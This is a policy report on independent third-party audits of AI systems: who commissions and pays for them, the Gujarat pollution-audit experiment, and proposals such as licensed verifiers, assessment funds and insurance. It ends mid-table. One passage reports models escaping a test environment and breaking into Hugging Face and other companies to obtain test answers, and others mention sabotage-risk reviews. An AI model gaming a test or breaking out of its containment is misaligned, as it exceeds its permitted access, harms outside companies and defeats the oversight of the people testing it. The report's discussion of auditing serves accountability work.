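# Independent third-party audits of AI models: who commissions them, what they cover and who can rely on the results

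## What an independent audit of an AI system is

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outsider examines the system or the organization behind it, weighs the evidence against stated criteria, and reports a conclusion. Outside auditors already do this for company accounts, aircraft and food. The practice is still new in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that such work was under way but was fragmented and largely ad hoc.

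AI companies have promised audits before there is agreement on what an audit is. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with work of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and has a commercial interest in how governments define these terms.

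### The parts of an audit

An audit has six parts. The *auditee* is the organization whose system or practices are examined, such as a company that sells hiring software. The *auditor* is a named outside firm or person. The *criteria* are the standards used to judge the software, such as a requirement that it advance women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The *evidence* might be a year of records on whom the software advanced. The *conclusion* is a reported judgment on whether the evidence meets the criteria, and the *intended readers* are the people the auditor writes for, perhaps employers considering buying the software. An examination without criteria can still produce useful findings, but it cannot give a pass or fail result.

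*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed current definition. It defines an audit as a methodical review, by someone qualified, of the evidence on an organization's activities, records, technology and statements about itself. The purpose is assurance, meaning justified confidence that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. The auditor's report should give the scope, the conclusion and the reasoning behind it, the conditions under which the conclusion holds, and how much confidence the work supports. Stating the level of confidence matters because readers tend to expect too much of an audit. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud, although the profession promises much less.

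Auditors can gather evidence without testing software. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method that relies on a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interviews with those people, and a rubric for grading both the process and its results.

### What an audit is not

Developers and regulators use several neighboring words almost interchangeably, and the differences decide what a reader can take from a report.

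An *evaluation* is a test of what a model does or can do. A tester might put several hundred questions about dangerous pathogens to a model and count the useful answers. An auditor treats that count as evidence and judges whether it is acceptable and whether the test measured the right thing. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has done both kinds of work. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), records that METR has partnered with developers to design and run evaluations and has cautioned against treating that work as meaningful oversight. METR later reviewed the developer Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, meaning a company whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art.

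Publications define "audit" and related terms differently, so a reader can learn rather little from the label on a report. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes a model, a system or an organization, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. They use "assessment" to cover both, and treat an audit as one rigorous kind of assessment. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, instead treats audits as a kind of "independent evaluation". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups together all work in which outsiders "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify" AI, without placing any of these terms above the others.

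The narrow sense of "evaluation" is more useful to anyone who has to commission the work, as an objection to the framework of Brundage and colleagues shows. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck separates generating facts (running a test, trying to break into a system) from analyzing evidence (judging the risk from all the facts together). He argues that the two require different skills and finds it odd that papers on AI auditing keep merging them. A firm that is good at breaking into computers is not especially qualified to judge a company's overall safety case. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this objection by letting a lead auditor subcontract to specialists, which puts both kinds of work under one contract but leaves them distinct.

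*Red teaming* is adversarial testing in which people attack a system to draw out harmful outputs or expose weaknesses. Bogen points out that it can serve two different aims. An organization needs a broad mix of testers, free to test as they like, to discover harms that nobody foresaw, but it needs specialists, fixed definitions and a protocol to find out whether a particular safeguard works. Readers can't tell which kind of testing took place, or who did it, if they are told only that a model "underwent red teaming".

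*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organization meets a standard, and it often rests on an audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that frontier developers already hold security credentials of this kind, including ISO certificates and SOC 2, an examination of how a company protects its customers' data. A newer offering pairs SOC 2 with a certificate for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. Certificates are appealing because they are easy to read, but this also makes them risky. Desai warns that customers can mistake narrow findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

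*Internal audit* is a company function that reports directly to the board on whether the company's governance, risk management and controls work. Gomez and colleagues note that a company may outsource some or all of it, so work done by an outside firm may still be internal audit. Internal auditors can in principle see everything, which few outsiders can. But Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

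Third-party work that only supplies expertise or capacity a developer lacks is not an audit, though it may be valuable. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists such work among the functions of third-party assessors and says it is less about evaluating safety claims.

### First, second and third party

Bogen describes the usual scheme, in which a company conducts a first-party review of its own products. A second-party reviewer has a contract with the company being audited, and a third-party reviewer is more independent than a second-party reviewer.

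Under this scheme, an audit firm that a vendor hires and pays is a second party. Brundage and colleagues would call the same firm a third party if its fee does not depend on the findings and its lead auditors hold no direct stake in the client. They would still like to replace payment by the auditee, and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), co-written by Bogen, refers only to organizations outside a system's developers and deployers and sets no condition about contracts.

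A workable definition of a third party is a person or organization that neither made nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. The contract is a separate question, because an auditor hoping for repeat business can soften a finding even when the fee is fixed. Bogen calls the border between second and third party ambiguous and suggests asking about control instead: who chose the systems and the questions, who decides what the public sees, and whether the reviewer wants a lasting relationship with the client.

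Two companies that sell hiring tools commissioned audits on different terms. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the audit firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not disclose how much influence the company had over the wording. The other company, pymetrics, hired academic researchers, who made their contract, audit protocol and budget public. They took the money as a grant to their university, paid before they delivered results. The contract barred pymetrics from editing or limiting the findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticized the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest. Bogen places both audits in the middle of a three-step scale of independence, below the work of journalists, academics and advocacy groups with no formal tie to the company. These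 outsiders have the most freedom to publish but usually the least access.

A written standard may not settle disputes over whether an evaluator is independent. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations, including an employment check. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

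### One hiring tool, 200 employers

Suppose a company builds a tool that scores job applications. The company is the tool's *developer*, and once it sells the tool it is also the *vendor*. Two hundred employers buy the tool and become its *deployers*. Each decides which jobs to use it for and the minimum score for an interview. If each employer receives 500 applications a year, the tool scores 100,000 a year. The applicants had no say in choosing the tool and may not know it exists.

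Someone could order an audit at almost any point along this chain. The vendor could order one before the first sale or every year afterwards, because it wants to catch faults before they lead to lawsuits and to have one favorable report to show to 200 customers. It also holds the code and training data, which an outsider can rarely examine without its consent.

An employer could order an audit of a hiring tool before buying it or once it is in use. The employer wants to know whether the tool treats its own applicants fairly, and whether it can prove that it took care if a rejected applicant sues or a regulator asks questions. It has records of who applied and who got an interview, but it usually can't examine how the tool works internally.

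Public authorities want audits to provide evidence of compliance, or of a breach that they can act on. The US Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements required the company to engage an outside reviewer to verify its compliance reports every quarter. Meta could propose the reviewer, and the government could accept the proposal or ask the court to choose someone else.

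Applicants have the most at stake but are the least able to order an audit. They want to know whether the tool treated them unfairly and, if it did, to have grounds for a challenge. For this they depend on regulators, or on journalists, academics and advocacy groups that test the tool from outside.

The economics favor auditing the tool at the vendor, since one audit there could replace 200, one for each employer. But the employers recruit different people for different jobs and set different cut-offs, so a result for the tool in general may not apply to any one of them.

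### A general model and the companies that build on it

The chain is longer for a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants. One developer trains the model, thousands of companies build products on it, and those companies' customers use the products in ways the developer may never hear about. The hiring tool above could be one of these products.

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing "upstream", at the developer, because an improvement there reaches every downstream application. Deployers could then rely on a shared assessment instead of each examining a model that few of them have the expertise to judge, and could later cite it as a sign of reasonable care. Insurers want data to price risk, and investors want to know their exposure. The developer gets an early warning of faults and results it can show to cautious customers and, if necessary, a court.

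The same paper holds that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it builds on. Assessments of particular uses remain necessary, because an audited model can still do harm in a hospital or a hiring department.

Independent audits of this kind are still rare. Safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or assessors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user.

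### What auditors examine

Bogen sorts examinations of AI systems by how widely they look. The four categories shade into one another.

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any harm, including ones that nobody has foreseen | Open-ended red teaming; interviews with communities that the system may affect |
| Structured | Harms on a list drawn up beforehand | Human rights impact assessment |
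| Focused | One harm in depth, or one procedural requirement | Bias audit; study of a system's effect on elections; the European Union's conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale |
| Specific | One harm or claim, by a defined metric, benchmark or requirement | Ratio of selection rates between groups; test for toxic output; check of a company's claim about its data practices |

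A narrow examination gives results that people can compare and act on, but it cannot find problems that its metric doesn't measure. New York City's law on hiring tools requires what it calls a bias audit. Bogen lists the law under "specific" because it requires calculating a ratio, though the name sounds like the "focused" category. The Center for Democracy and Technology judges that this scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully.

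This report returns to two objects of audit, which require different things of the auditor. One is a harm that the auditor can count among the people it affects. The hiring tool has already accepted some applicants and rejected others, so with good records the auditor can compare acceptance rates for women and men, or for different ethnic groups. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to get the records, choose which people to count and decide how large a gap is too large.

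An audit can also examine a developer's claim that a model is safe, for instance that it will not sabotage the developer's work or help a novice build a biological weapon. The harm may not have happened yet, and the aim is to prevent it, so the auditor has to work from tests and documents. The auditor checks whether the tests measured the danger in question, whether the developer ran them on the version it released, whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and whether the company left anything out. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was work of this kind. Buck classes it as analysis of evidence, since METR was reviewing a case that Anthropic had made. How confident the auditor can be depends heavily on access, which Brundage and colleagues grade on a scale of four assurance levels.

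In either case, a reader of an audit report needs to know who ordered the audit, what it covered, and who besides the client may use it. Whoever orders an audit usually has a large say in its scope, and the scope limits who can safely rely on the result. If the vendor of the hiring tool commissions an audit on data from all its customers, the report may meet the vendor's needs but leave one of the 200 employers unsure whether the findings apply to its own applicants.

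## Choosing who commissions and pays for the audit

Whoever commissions an audit usually selects the auditor, pays it and receives its report. A law or contract can divide these roles among different parties. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the largest AI developers would choose and pay their own assessor, but the assessor would have to send its report to the developer and a federal official at the same time. In the Indian state of Gujarat, software selects the firm that audits a factory's pollution, and the factory pays a fixed price.

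An auditor that wants more work has a reason to please whoever selects it. Whoever sets the fee decides how much work the auditor can afford to do. Whoever sees the report first can delay it, press for changes to its wording or withhold it. Even a company that pays for an audit has little leverage over an auditor it did not choose and whose fee it cannot change, though arguments about AI audits tend to focus on who pays.

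### When the auditee chooses and pays

The developer usually chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and controls access to its systems. It may have good reasons for wanting an audit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessors who use different methods can show whether a safety conclusion holds up. But an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. The developer can also look for a lenient auditor or steer the scope away from its weak spots.

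The standard warning is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts. Credit ratings are a closer parallel because bond issuers pay the agencies that grade them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

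Such cases show that the incentive is real, but not how many audits it corrupts or whether a different arrangement would help. Duflo and colleagues measured both in a field experiment.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

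Nobody trusted the results. Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. The sampling and laboratory work would have cost much more than that, so auditors were presumably making up some of the readings. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory look. Industry went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half, chosen by lot, stayed under the old rules. For the others the researchers changed four things:

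- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900). That covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days after the audit.
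- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

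| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |

The clustering just under the limit is strong evidence that auditors invented some readings, choosing numbers that passed without looking too good. Under the old rules, they reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found 59% over it.

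Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the new rules applied. So even if better auditors chose the better-paid work, that doesn't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed a plant's behavior only where they exposed it to a serious penalty, which the regulator used mainly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold,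 but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme values shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine. They estimate a benefit of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

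The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every treated plant received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that step had no randomized comparison. The researchers expect the changes to depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If back-checks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win contracts. The researchers also measured only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

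Gujarat adopted a version of the scheme statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who audits whom, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research center to which the experimenters belong. Plants again pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but no longer choose their auditors. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since.

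### What carries over to AI

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest as the plant audits. Certificates, workload limits and compulsory rotation did not keep auditors honest while the plant chose the auditor and nobody checked the readings, and that finding applies to AI audits too. A very low fee is a warning sign in any field. If an audit of a hiring tool costs less than obtaining and cleaning the records would, a buyer should ask what the auditor did.

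Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Smokestack emissions have a true value, and a second team with the same equipment can measure them again within days. In Gujarat, the sampling and travel that auditors had apparently been skipping cost only about $520 per plant for the year.

A bias audit of a hiring tool comes fairly close to this. A second auditor with the same records of who applied and who advanced can repeat the calculation in an afternoon. The auditor can't tell from those records alone whether the company left some applicants out, so a proper back-check would draw the data from the tool again. There may also be enough vendors and employers for a regulator to assign auditors at random and see which auditors report unusually favorable results. If a law set a pass mark, the regulator could look for results bunched just above it.

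An audit of a developer's claim that its model won't help anyone build a weapon is much harder to verify than a smokestack reading. A second team would need the same specialist skills and the same sensitive access. Two competent teams might still disagree, because a model's measured performance depends on the testers' skill. There is no agreed correct answer on which to base an accuracy bonus. And with only a handful of frontier developers, there are too few audits to identify a lenient auditor statistically.

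Part of the Gujarat method could still be used here. An outside team could rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, or check the auditor's conclusions against the raw logs. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the responsible official order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But the official would not have to order one, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew that someone would re-measure a fifth of their readings.

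Random assignment also depends on auditors being interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing standardized work in the first year of the experiment. Frontier AI has far fewer qualified assessors, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. To address this difficulty in financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's books.

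### Assignment by a regulator or a common fund

When a regulator assigns auditors, the auditee cannot choose its own, and the regulator can require the report to be sent to it. The regulator can also have access written into law and charge the auditee a fixed fee, as Gujarat does. The auditor's future work then depends on the regulator's opinion, which rewards accuracy only if the regulator can recognize it. A weak regulator may assign the wrong specialists or leave reports unread. Regulators also need enough auditors to assign. For the European Union, the think tank interface recommends a clear accreditation scheme under the EU's AI Office, and public grants and competitions to build up a market of assessors.

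Companies could set up something similar without waiting for a law. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors on behalf of all the companies that contribute. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a leading company, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American corporations pay for their financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and rotate them among companies, and assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

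If a nonprofit fund paid assessors, an assessor's next payment would no longer depend on the developer it had just reported on. But the money would still come from the industry being audited. The fund might be less willing to hire an assessor that was hard on every developer, and a company that disliked its results could stop contributing unless a law or binding agreement prevented it. The nonprofit's governance therefore matters as much as its funding. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors also need sufficient access, which a voluntary fund would have to negotiate with each member.

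Unlike the Gujarat scheme, the proposal has no routine re-testing of the assessors' work, although it covers central payment and independent selection and mentions review by a second person. A fund of this size could set aside part of its budget for re-testing. Without it, assessors would face few consequences for careless work, even though their income would no longer depend on pleasing the developer.

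### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

The leading American proposals let the developer choose and pay the auditor, and rely on licensing to keep the auditor honest. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and licenses private bodies that compete to work out how to achieve them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for an opt-in version. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that, under his proposal, developers certified by a licensed body would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers cause by misusing the model. The nonprofit Fathom turned these ideas into model legislation and supports the FRONTIER Act, which it describes as building a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

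Supporters point out that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that fixed technical rules go out of date within months. They argue that private specialists can keep up, and that competition gives these specialists a reason to improve their methods.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield (2026) add an argument about who learns of failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. The public knows about these incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them. A periodic assessment might also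 have missed the break-ins, but the developer would at least not control the findings of an assessor that reports directly to government.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced on July 23, 2026 and pending in committee (LegiScan, 2026), would put much of this into law. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which would report at least every six months. The IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to pose an unacceptable catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects reputation to help too, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent.

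Weil (2026), a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition will have the opposite effect. A verifier that needs repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer that can choose among several will choose the most lenient. A certificate that also protects the developer from lawsuits makes this worse, since the developer then needs to do only what earns the certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

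Weil's second point is that a government body that licenses private verifiers can catch a lenient one only if it can second-guess the verifier's technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers.

The evidence favors Weil on the main point. The regulator could already revoke the certificates of Gujarat's auditors, and 29% of the readings were still false. King's argument about reputation doesn't answer the objection, because a developer would want speed and competence in a lenient verifier too. But the FRONTIER Act has features that the old Gujarat system lacked, including the power to order repeat assessments and a procedure for convening expert panels to advise on licenses. Checking a sample of a verifier's work also takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The model could work if the licensing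 body has specialist staff and a budget for re-testing, but probably not if it only reads reports.

### Making insurers the commissioning party

Weil proposes instead requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would decide whether to examine the developer itself or hire a specialist to do so, and it would receive the results. The developer would bear the cost through its premium. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and could lose the client to a competitor if it overestimated it. It would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer after the policy began. Policies would run for a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment.

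Weil notes that Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American company whose safety mark appears on electrical goods, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which is why defenders of private verification cite it. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because people who buy electrical goods don't want their own homes to burn down. A rogue AI model may instead harm a company that never bought it, so customers put less pressure on the developer. He prefers the approach of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate cars because they pay for crashes.

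An Institute for Law & AI post on insurance adds that insurers sometimes pay for safety measures that benefit everyone. A homeowner has little reason to pay for fire protection that mainly helps the neighbors, but a company that insures the whole street has a reason to pay for it.

The proposal's most serious weakness concerns catastrophes. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and accepts that no private insurer could cover a loss of that size. An insurer has no reason to charge for losses beyond the point at which it would go bankrupt. Weil concedes that, for such risks, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would add public oversight, a duty to disclose risk assessments, and liability for false ones. Trout (2024) proposes that the government take on these losses and charge developers a price that reflects the risk. That would restore the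 incentive, but the government would need expertise in estimating the risk, which Weil's plan was meant to make unnecessary.

Weil replies that the precautions against ordinary and extreme harms largely overlap, for example better containment during testing. This is plausible for security failures like the Hugging Face break-in, but less convincing for dangers that don't cause smaller accidents first.

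Insurers also can't tell which AI models their clients run or whether the promised safeguards exist. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most fundamental failure in the market for AI insurance. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed the means to verify their clients' security.

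Clients are also reluctant to let insurers inspect their AI systems. They fear that the insurer will use what it finds against them in a claim dispute, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The insurer may also prefer not to know about a weakness, because somebody may sue it for negligence if it finds one and does nothing.

Some insurers are leaving the market instead. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Weil expects that a legal requirement to carry insurance will create the missing market, and points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. But such a requirement creates demand without obliging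 any particular insurer to sell.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without legal liability, since a company that nobody can successfully sue has little to insure.

Insurance and licensed verification may depend on each other. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't enter the market until somebody independent supplies trustworthy assessments. An insurer that relied on an IVO would stand to lose money if the IVO was too lenient, which would provide the check that Weil finds missing. The combination seems best suited to fairly common harms that money can repair. Insurers could learn from claims over a faulty hiring tool, for example, but could hardly do so for a catastrophe that has never happened.

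### Deployers and uninvited outsiders

A deployer that commissions its own audit has mixed incentives. An employer buying a hiring tool wants to know the tool's faults, but after a year of use it may face lawsuits over those faults and prefer a clean report. New York City's law places its audit duty on employers, though an employer needs the vendor's help to look inside the tool, and a small employer may not be able to afford a serious audit. The practical remedy is to negotiate before signing, either for a right to audit in the purchase contract or for a joint audit by several customers who choose the auditor together.

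Researchers and journalists can also test a system without the developer's invitation, with funding from a university, newsroom or charity. Their major advantage is that their income doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. In a comment on Buck's notes on risk assessment, a member of the research group Redwood writes that losing its official relationships with AI developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten its existence. An organization that depends on such relationships for its income might not survive losing them.

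Besides poor access, auditors with this independence face legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarizes an October 2024 workshop where speakers called for "safe harbors", or legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover tests of a system's security, but that the law should also explicitly cover tests for bias, toxicity or other harmful outputs. Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, said that auditors lack protection against retaliation.

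Testers also lack an established way to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that a flaw in a developer's model affects every company that builds on it, and that it is unclear whom a tester should tell. Software security has rules for reporting flaws, and several speakers wanted to adapt them to AI. Even if testers were fully protected, an uninvited audit could show that a harm exists but rarely that one is absent, so it can't replace an audit that certifies compliance.

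### The case for letting the auditee pay

Despite its record, payment by the auditee has a reasonable defense, which is that a company will show an auditor it chose, under a confidentiality agreement, things it would not show a stranger. In Europe, interface similarly wants assessors with whom developers feel confident sharing information. This argument is strong while audits are voluntary but weakens once the law compels access. The FRONTIER Act would do this by giving verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

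Developers can also arrange audits faster themselves, because they can hire an auditor weeks before a release without waiting for a fund or an agency to select one. An auditor that returns each year already knows the developer's systems. That familiarity can also bring the auditor too close to its client, so a law could require developers to change auditors after several years.

A paid auditor also has duties under its contract, and the client can sue if the work is careless. A volunteer usually owes the developer no such duty. But a client has little reason to sue over a report that was too favorable, and the people harmed by the mistake are seldom parties to the contract. Outside readers can hold the auditor liable only if the contract or the law allows it. The FRONTIER Act moves toward this by requiring the verifier's lead partner to sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits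 nothing material.

Reputation can also help. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But they add that reputation has recently failed in American markets with only a few large audit firms, where it should work best.

Brundage and colleagues would accept for-profit auditors with safeguards such as public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on selling other services to the same client. These safeguards make it more tolerable for a developer to pay for its own audit, but the stronger remedy is for the developer to let someone else choose the auditor, or to agree that regulators or customers receive the full report at the same time it does. Someone without a stake in the result should then recheck part of the work.

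The table applies this reasoning to common situations. Only random assignment with back-checks has a controlled trial behind it, and that trial concerned factories.

| Situation | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer wants to find faults before release | Developer | Developer | Developer | The developer later presents the work as independent assurance |
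| A vendor wants one bias audit to show to many employers | A group of customers, or an accrediting body | Vendor, at a fee fixed in advance | Vendor and customers together | The result does not fit a particular employer |
| An employer wants to check a tool on its own applicants | Employer | Employer | Employer | The vendor withholds data or technical details |
| A regulator enforces an audit duty on many companies | Regulator, at random | Auditees, at a fixed fee | Regulator and auditee together | Nobody rechecks the results or penalizes violations |
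| A frontier developer claims that catastrophic risk is low | Regulator or independent fund, from a licensed pool | Developers, through a levy | Regulator and developer together | Too few qualified auditors; no repeat tests |
| Harms are fairly common and money can repair them | Insurer | Developer or deployer, through the premium | Insurer, with a duty to disclose | Insurers exclude AI or set prices without looking |
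| A company refuses to let anyone examine a suspected harm | Outside researchers or journalists | Grants or a newsroom | The public, after notice to the company | Legal threats; access no better than a user's |

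## Choosing an auditor and checking its independence

Whoever selects the auditor, whether a vendor, an employer, an insurer or a regulator, has to check that it is both independent and skilled. It makes sense to start with independence, because it is easier to check and a firm that helped build the system is the wrong choice however skilled it is.

### Ties to the system and the company

The first check is whether the auditor has worked on the system it would audit, because an auditor that helped design a hiring tool, or the safety controls around a model, would be judging its own work. This check applies to individual staff as well as the firm, since the firm may have hired people from the company it now audits.

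An auditor's independence also depends on whether anyone on the audit team works for the developer or did so until recently. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between the two, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many people in such a small field, they would let a recent employee of the developer do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. An audit firm could abuse this by appointing a lead auditor in name only while the subcontractor runs the audit. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings makes that riskier, and signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

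Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and people who have left a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They leave open how to treat small indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes a listed AI company.

A fee that depends on the result should rule an auditor out, even if the dependence is disguised, for example as a final installment due only if the tool passes. If the fee is fixed, the buyer should still ask what share of the firm's income comes from this client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the level at which independence is at risk. A firm with five equal clients gets 20% from each, so an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would probably exceed that level.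 Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit, unless audit firms also take on other clients.

The auditor may sell other services to the auditee. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes being both auditor and consultant as a serious conflict of interest that may erode public trust. The buyer should ask for a list of everything the auditor has recently sold to the auditee. If the auditee is an employer, the list should also cover sales to the tool's vendor.

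Later employment with the client is the hardest tie to check, because it hasn't happened yet. An auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to be lenient. The buyer can only write a restriction on such employment into the contract.

### Two legal tests of independence

New York City defines an independent auditor in section 5-300 of its rules on hiring tools, printed in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*. California's definition is in a law on registering AI auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final text. Both definitions contain a general test, and they differ more in their specific clauses. Under the general tests, New York City's auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and California's must have no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

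| Check | New York City, section 5-300 | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
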